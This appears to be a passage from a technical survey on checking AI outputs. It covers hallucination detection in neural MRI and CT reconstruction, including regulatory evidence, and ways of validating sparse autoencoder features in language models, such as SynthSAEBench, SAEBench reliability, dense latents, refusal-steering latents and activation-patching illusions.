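Iagaru and colleagues also give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a detail $\mathbf{d}$ to transfer to an image $\mathbf{x}$ that lacks it. As in the earlier proof of detail transfer, the same data can come from either image (here with a linear forward operator $\mathbf{A}$):

$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}) + \mathbf{e}', \qquad \mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} - \mathbf{A}\mathbf{d} .$$

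This requires $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{e}'$ to be small enough to count as noise. If the detail $\mathbf{d}$ has length at least $2\eta$, an output within $\eta$ of $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}$ is accurate for a patient who has the detail, but at least $\eta$ from the truth for one who doesn't.

The theorem therefore implies that, for a method whose outputs are realistic and fit the data, detail transfer occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The method must be accurate to within $\eta$ on the image with the detail for all the noise under consideration, and it must reproduce that image exactly for at least one case of that noise. It follows that such a method can only add details that change the measurements by at most twice the noise limit.

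The theorem mostly restates the definition of detail transfer, with both conditions now applying to the image that has the detail. This is useful in practice because a developer can choose and test that image without knowing what any particular patient's brain looks like.

### Searching past scans for alternatives

Calculating the diameter exactly would require every realistic image. Iagaru and colleagues instead estimate it from a collection of past images, using two algorithms. The first calculates the measurements each image would produce, marks the images whose measurements match the new data to within the noise, and calculates the distances between the marked images. The second algorithm picks the largest distance.

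Adding images can raise the estimate but never lower it, and the estimate approaches the true diameter from below if the collection eventually covers every kind of realistic image. Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit on the worst-case error. But the full estimate is not a safe upper limit on false details, because the collection may lack an image that would increase it.

In the MRI search, no two of the more than 16,500 brain slices were close enough to count as alternatives for the same scan. The scans were simulated at 8X acceleration. Even for the slices with the most similar measurements, a U-Net could reconstruct the differences between them, so those differences were more than noise.

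Satellite images were easier because each pixel in a low-resolution image depends only on a small area of the ground. The researchers could cut 179 images into more than 160,000 patches and find alternatives for each one separately. The same approach would be difficult for MRI, where every recorded frequency depends on the whole slice.

### Pasting a detail into a scan

For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues had to construct the alternatives themselves. A radiologist who worries that a reconstruction has missed a cyst could proceed as follows:

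1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the recorded data.
2. Copy a cyst from another patient's scan and move it to the suspicious place.
3. Remove the part of the cyst that the scanner would have recorded, which leaves only its null-space part.
4. Blend this into the reconstruction and look at the result.

If the result looks like a real cyst, the scan cannot rule one out. If the cyst has become unrecognizable, the recorded data contain evidence about it, so the radiologist can trust the reconstruction on that point. The radiologist can similarly test whether the network could have invented a suspicious detail by pasting healthy tissue over it.

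The researchers pasted blood vessels, a different central ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) and a pineal cyst into brain scans, and also removed some vessels. The altered scans all looked realistic. When the researchers calculated measurements from these scans and gave them to a U-Net, it reconstructed images without the changes, so it would miss the cyst in a patient who really had it.

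Much of a larger mass, by contrast, affected the recorded frequencies, and the part left in the null space looked quite unlike the original. A method that fits the data therefore could not invent that mass. The researchers were unsure whether the altered scan still looked realistic. If it did, the U-Net's failure to show the change would be another serious omission.

To test the limits numerically, they replaced the central ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs in which the two versions had similar enough measurements and the reconstructions fit the data. The U-Net's worst error on each pair was usually more than half the distance between the two versions, but close to that size. In some cases it exceeded the full distance, because two versions are a very incomplete sample of the feasible set. The U-Net's output usually matched neither version.

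The pasting method needs a known linear forward operator and a person to judge whether the result is realistic. It also tests only what the radiologist thinks to check. The false temporal-lobe signals in the earlier clinical cases were suspicious enough to prompt a check, but a missing lesion might not be.

### Methods that rely on disagreement

Another approach generates many reconstructions that fit the same data and measures how much they differ at each pixel. Where they differ a lot, the data do not determine the image. The method does not require the true image, and the differences are easy to display as a map.

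Agreement among reconstructions is less informative, because they all come from the same prior. If a network has learned that images like (3, 1) are common, every attempt at the two-pixel problem might return (3, 1). The spread would then be zero, even though (2, 2) fits the data equally well. Iagaru and colleagues warn that maps of this spread can present hallucinations as high-confidence details. Asking an activation oracle the same question repeatedly has the same weakness.

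The methods differ mainly in the information they require:

| Method | True image | Forward operator | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-space map | No | Yes | Conflicts with the recorded data |
| Null-space map | Yes | Yes | Errors that come from the prior |
| sFRC | Yes | No | Patches with wrong or missing detail |
| CHEM | Yes | No | Unusually large errors in edges and textures |
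| Search for alternatives | No, but many past images | Yes, or paired examples | A lower limit on the worst-case error |
| Detail pasting | No | Yes, and linear | Whether a chosen detail could be false or missing |
| Spread among reconstructions | No | Usually | Areas where the network's answers differ |

The methods that identify actual errors in the null space all need the true image, so they belong in development. The others can be used in a hospital, but they show only possible errors. Antun and colleagues' search for damaging perturbations also belongs in development, and Kc and colleagues note that it provides no direct way to find the false details in a particular image.

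### Evidence for regulators

Most reconstruction software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That standard does not in itself require a test for hallucinations. Kc and colleagues report that FDA authorizations of AI software for reconstructing and processing images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018.

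They also review the usual tests for such software and conclude that none was designed to find hallucinations. Apart from overall scores such as PSNR, the simplest tests use phantoms, physical objects with known contents, such as disks, wires and bars in a uniform material. Phantoms show whether a scanner reproduces sharp edges, correct distances and correct brightness. For a linear method, the response to simple shapes predicts the response to complicated ones. A network is not linear, and it may reproduce a disk perfectly but still add a false loop of bowel, since nothing in the phantom resembles bowel.

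Task-based studies are closer to medical use. In these studies, a person or a computer model decides whether an image contains a small, faint signal that researchers inserted. This can reveal that a network erases such signals. But the results apply only to the signals and backgrounds tested, while hallucinations vary and are hard to predict.

In reader studies, several radiologists interpret many cases with and without the new method. If the study compares their diagnoses with confirmed ones, a diagnosis based on a convincing false lesion will count as a mistake, so the study can detect harm from hallucinations even if it doesn't identify the cause. However, to show with 95% confidence that harmful false details affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, a study would need about 3,000 patients without a single case.

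Kc and colleagues work at the FDA, but they state that their paper does not represent the agency's policy. They offer sFRC as a laboratory test that developers may use, and cite no FDA rule requiring it or any other hallucination test. FDA reviewers can still ask a manufacturer for more evidence about a particular product.

Requiring sFRC would also mean agreeing on a threshold. Kc and colleagues applied it to an advanced CT method that reconstructs images from only 36 views. sFRC flagged nothing with a threshold of 0.33 and patches 64 pixels wide, but it flagged several areas with a threshold of 0.50 and patches 48 pixels wide. A comparison with the complete scan confirmed errors in those areas: abnormal-looking bowel, false dark bands and missing boundaries between muscles. The same reconstruction could pass or fail depending on the settings, and the right settings depend on the type of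 scan and the part of the body.

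## Testing whether a feature belongs to the model

No one has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Each test rules out some ways a latent can be false, but not others. The table below starts with planted features because they test the method rather than any particular latent. The other rows run from the weakest to the strongest evidence about a latent in a real model.

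| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | Large errors by the method on data of this kind | Whether a real model's features are similar |
| Description or benchmark score | A latent with no consistent firing pattern | Wrong directions, and patterns that need no learned feature |
| Comparison with random networks and dictionaries | Patterns that appear without learning | Errors that training rewards |
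| Agreement between training runs | Accidents of one run | Errors that every run repeats |
| Retraining after removal | A kind of latent that the training procedure produces from any activations | Whether the individual latents are correct |
| Intervention | A direction that later layers ignore | Wrong labels, and effects that don't occur in normal use |

### Planted features

Researchers who generate artificial activations choose which features the activations contain, so they can measure exactly how well an SAE recovers those features. Many earlier such tests were small or used features that occurred independently of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger standard test with 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space.

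Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees of 85 each. A child feature can occur only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Random correlations add further dependencies. The most common features occur in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about one in 2,000. On average, 34 features are present in an activation. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

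The benchmark has two measures of recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |\,\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{f}_i\,| .$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and all directions have length 1. Random directions would score about 0.15. The other measure, F1, compares when each latent fires with when its closest feature is present. Suppose absorption makes a latent miss 40% of the inputs that contain its feature, but its direction is exactly right and it never fires by mistake. It contributes 1 to the MCC, but its F1 is 0.75. An SAE with 4,096 latents could score perfectly on both measures and still miss 12,288 features.

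No SAE design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained some information that the SAEs failed to extract.

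Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but did badly on both recovery measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Evidently, the greater overlap created more ways to build an activation from the wrong directions.

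The ranking of designs depends on how researchers run the test. When Korznikov and colleagues used the training settings from their own artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK. This average also differs from the MCC, which doesn't require each feature to have a latent.

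### How far planted results transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on SynthSAEBench is unlikely to work on a language model, because the benchmark satisfies the assumption behind SAEs that features are directions. They also show that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs trained on real models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs make better classifiers than their reconstruction quality would suggest, ordinary supervised classifiers beat SAEs, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision.

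These parallels suggest that the benchmark can help researchers choose between designs. But an F1 of 0.88 on planted features may not hold for Gemma, because nobody knows how many features Gemma has or how strongly they are correlated. Some features may not be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" that they didn't think to include.

Failure on SynthSAEBench is more informative than success, but neither is conclusive. Its directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma has far fewer features, the benchmark is harder than the real task in this respect.

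Artificial activations also can't reveal phantom computations, because no network computed them. Testing for those requires a network with a known mechanism, such as the small logic network whose two steps a cross-layer transcoder represented as one. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and others at DeepMind released in 2023, converts short programs into transformer weights. But it normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and others published in 2024, contains small transformers trained to carry out known steps in known components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench isn't directly applicable to SAEs.

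Models that play board games offer a compromise, because researchers know the position on the board after every move and can look for latents that match it. But the model may represent the position in different terms than the researchers do. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that a model trained on Othello moves represents pieces as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. A researcher who looked only for latents that track black pieces could have wrongly judged the "mine" and "theirs" latents to be false.

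### An audit of benchmark scores

For real models, many researchers use SAEBench, a public collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests by repeating each one on the same SAE, tracking scores during training, and comparing three of the tests with the true answers in SynthSAEBench. Chanin helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

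The two tests that failed were targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP measures whether an SAE keeps similar concepts apart. Given classifiers for several professions, for example, it removes the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is high if that classifier gets much worse and the others don't. SCR starts from a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

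With 500 latents removed, the SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents. On planted features, the standard TPP score had almost no correlation with MCC. The standard SCR score had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked an SAE with perfect latents below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

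The other tests are less misleading but noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents and calculated how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the minimum reliable difference at the 95% level is

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s .$$

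| Test | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Editing facts, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Editing facts, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.075 |
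| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For example, if two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on the larger probing test with five latents, a researcher shouldn't conclude that the second is better. These limits apply to one run of the test per SAE. They can differ by up to a factor of about two for other SAEs, and they don't include the variation from retraining an SAE.

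To measure that variation, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. The versions differed by clearly more than the noise on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the scores, the best version was different for each seed. The probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable overall. It could distinguish very different designs, but even it had trouble distinguishing versions of one design, which is the kind of comparison most SAE research involves.

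A reliable score can still fail to detect an important fault. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and the probing score at 0.881, while the "disentangle" score for editing facts fell from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP and SCR, despite their other problems, also dropped to about zero. As with the frozen random dictionaries, the descriptions and probing scores depended only on when the latents fired.

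### Retraining after removing dense latents

SAE latents are supposed to fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to describe, and researchers suspected they were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing part of the activations and training again.

Researchers took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning all the directions that combinations of those latents can produce. They set this part of every activation to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of latents that were not dense. The SAE trained without the dense subspace had very few dense latents, while the control still had many. The result was the same for dictionaries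 of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

If the training procedure produced dense latents from any activations, it should have produced new ones in the remaining directions, as it did in the control, but hardly any appeared. The new SAEs used the same procedure, so the difference must come from what the researchers removed. This test is useful for a whole class of latents but not for a single one, because no latent can return once its direction has been removed from the data.

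The result also doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature. Most dense latents point in almost exactly the opposite direction to another one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes these pairs to SAE training. Latents in a standard SAE can't be negative, so a quantity that varies between −3 and 3 needs one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values. The pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that the subspace spanned by the dense latents is stable across training seeds, but the individual latents are not. The subspace therefore comes from the model, while its division into latents comes from the SAE.

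Sun and colleagues also studied how the model uses these directions. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. Others affect how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. Removing one of these in the last layer clearly changed the spread, but much less when the researchers prevented the model from adjusting the overall scale of its activations. The model therefore seems to use this direction to control how confident its predictions are. Some similar directions had almost no effect, so a direction can persist in the activations without an obvious use.

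### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Intervening on a latent's direction tests more directly whether the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, provide one of the clearer positive cases. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

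They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that separate known from unknown names. To avoid latents specific to one subject, they ranked each latent by its worst result across the four categories. One of the best latents fired on known names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on invented ones such as Wilson Brown and *20 Angry Men*. The pattern also held for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

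The chat version of Gemma 2 often declines to answer questions about people it doesn't know. When the researchers added the direction of the latent for unknown names, the 2B model refused almost all of the 100 questions in each category. It even declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the direction for known names lowered refusals only slightly on average, though in one example the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown instead of refusing.

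The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves. A change that large in any direction might disrupt a model, so the researchers also tested ten random latents at the same strength for comparison. They then changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the direction for unknown names, and refusals fell sharply. This result is better evidence than the effect of adding the direction, because it shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on the direction.

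A partial explanation of how the latents work makes the result more convincing. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them normally retrieve facts from the end of a name. Adding the direction for unknown names made these heads attend less to the name, and adding the direction for known names made them attend more.

The SAEs had been trained on the base model, before Google trained the chat model to refuse, so the latents are unlikely to merely describe refusals in the SAEs' training text. The labels are less certain, because "unknown" could reflect a check for stored facts about a name or only that the name is unfamiliar. Testing familiar names for which the model has no stored facts would help distinguish these possibilities.

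### Patching and dormant pathways

An intervention can change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one input to another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

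$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

The information reaches the output through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also contains $x$, but the output ignores it. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Patching along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 gives

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v} ,$$

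where $\mathbf{h}'$ comes from the other input. Suppose we patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have found where the network stores $x$, yet $h_3$ never changed. It picked up the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which the output ignores, and transferred it to $h_2$, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

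They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". To look for the model's representation of which name came first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. Patching the direction learned in the MLP of one middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%.

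At least 2,304 of this MLP's 3,072 activation dimensions lie in the null space of its output weights, so changes to them have no effect on later layers. When the researchers removed the null-space part of the learned direction, patching reduced the model's confidence in the right answer by only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation raised that confidence by 8%. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original.

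In contrast, a direction in the main activation after the same layer passed the checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read, and 123.6% when they patched the whole activation. The direction was also similar to the one that most strongly affects those heads' choice between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching, but they want additional evidence that the model normally uses the patched direction.

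### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects correct directions. In the toy network, patching $h_3$ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. They calculate that removing the null-space part of that direction reduces the output to 1.8, so the network's true pathway would count as an illusion.

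This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as in the original method, the output is 5 again and $h_3$ passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the three hidden values, and both directions point along it once the null space is removed. Either way, removing the null space doesn't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. It worked better in GPT-2, where many dimensions remain after the removal.

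Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may produce only the answer it was trained on and work for no other fact.

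When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they got similar numbers: patching changed 4% of answers through the MLP and 70% through the main activation. They also concluded that the MLP contains hardly any information about the order of the names. The dispute is mainly about what to call a direction that works when patched but not in normal use. Wu and colleagues are right that it is a real fact about the network's geometry, but a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 normally answers would still be wrong to cite that direction as the explanation.

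In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole activation had an effect of −8%. If the effects add exactly, the remaining directions contributed about −55%, which is left out when only the learned direction is patched.

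Researchers find such directions so often because DAS training usually rewards a larger effect, which favors directions whose effect the rest of the activation opposes. In tests on fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction is somewhat inflated, since it scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

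Comparing a direction with the whole activation is a useful check, but it can't detect every illusion. In the toy network, the illusory direction and the whole hidden state both change the output from 1 to 5. SAE latents are less prone to this problem than DAS directions because SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output. But a researcher who tries thousands of latents and reports the one with the largest effect is also selecting for inflated effects, and should test that latent again on new inputs.

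### One candidate taken through the checks

In this hypothetical example, a researcher trains an SAE on a middle layer of a language model and finds a latent that an automated description labels "quoted speech". The label is plausible because the model must track whether a quotation is open in order to close it.

The researcher first checks the choice of SAE. On planted features, one design has a higher explained variance (0.93 against 0.88), but a second has a higher F1 (0.85 against 0.60). The researcher keeps the second because the aim is to find features. Two versions of it score 0.801 and 0.806 on the larger probing test. The difference is below the 0.008 minimum for calling either version better, so the researcher uses the one that needs less compute.

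The researcher next tests the label on 100,000 new tokens from novels, news and computer code. Of these, 5,000 are in quoted speech, and the latent fires on 4,500 of them. It also fires on 2,850 other tokens, so only 61% of its firings are correct. But 2,400 of these apparent errors are on text between quotation marks in code, so the researcher changes the label to "inside quotation marks", which applies to 8,000 of the tokens. Precision is now 94% and recall 86%, for an F1 of 0.90. Many of the misses are in song titles, where a more specific latent fires instead. This looks like absorption, and the researcher notes that the latent isn't a complete detector.

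To test whether the pattern requires a trained model, the researcher repeats the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. The best latent there has an F1 of 0.35, and the best latent with a frozen random encoder reaches 0.50. Both are far below 0.90, so the researcher continues. If either had reached 0.85, the firing pattern would have been almost no evidence of a learned feature.

The researcher then trains five more SAEs with new seeds and different text. Four contain a close match. The fifth has one latent for speech and another for code, and the original direction lies almost entirely in the plane they span. The researcher concludes that the direction probably doesn't depend on one training run or one collection of text, but stops describing it as an indivisible feature. Removing the direction and training again would add little evidence, because the latent could not return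 even if it were an artifact.

For the intervention, the researcher writes pairs of sentences that are identical except that one has an opening quotation mark. At the end of a quoted sentence, the model gives a closing mark a probability of 60%. Patching in the whole activation from the unquoted version lowers this to 20%, and patching only the latent's direction lowers it to 32%, so the direction accounts for 28 of the 40 percentage points. Patching the direction of any of ten random latents changes the probability by at most one point. If patching the original latent's direction had lowered the probability to 5%, below the 20% from patching the whole activation, the researcher would have suspected an inflated effect.

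A dormant pathway is still possible, so the researcher removes the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read. The effect is still 26 points. Even without intervention, the remaining part differs clearly between quoted and unquoted sentences, which a dormant direction would not do. Preventing the model from writing to the direction also makes it leave more quotations unclosed in ordinary text.

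The researcher accepts that the model represents being inside quotation marks along this direction and uses that representation to close quotations. A claim about how the model computes the representation would need separate evidence from a transcoder and a check such as Jacobian matching. The researcher also decides not to rely on the latent alone to detect quoted text, because it misses 14% of the tokens it should detect.
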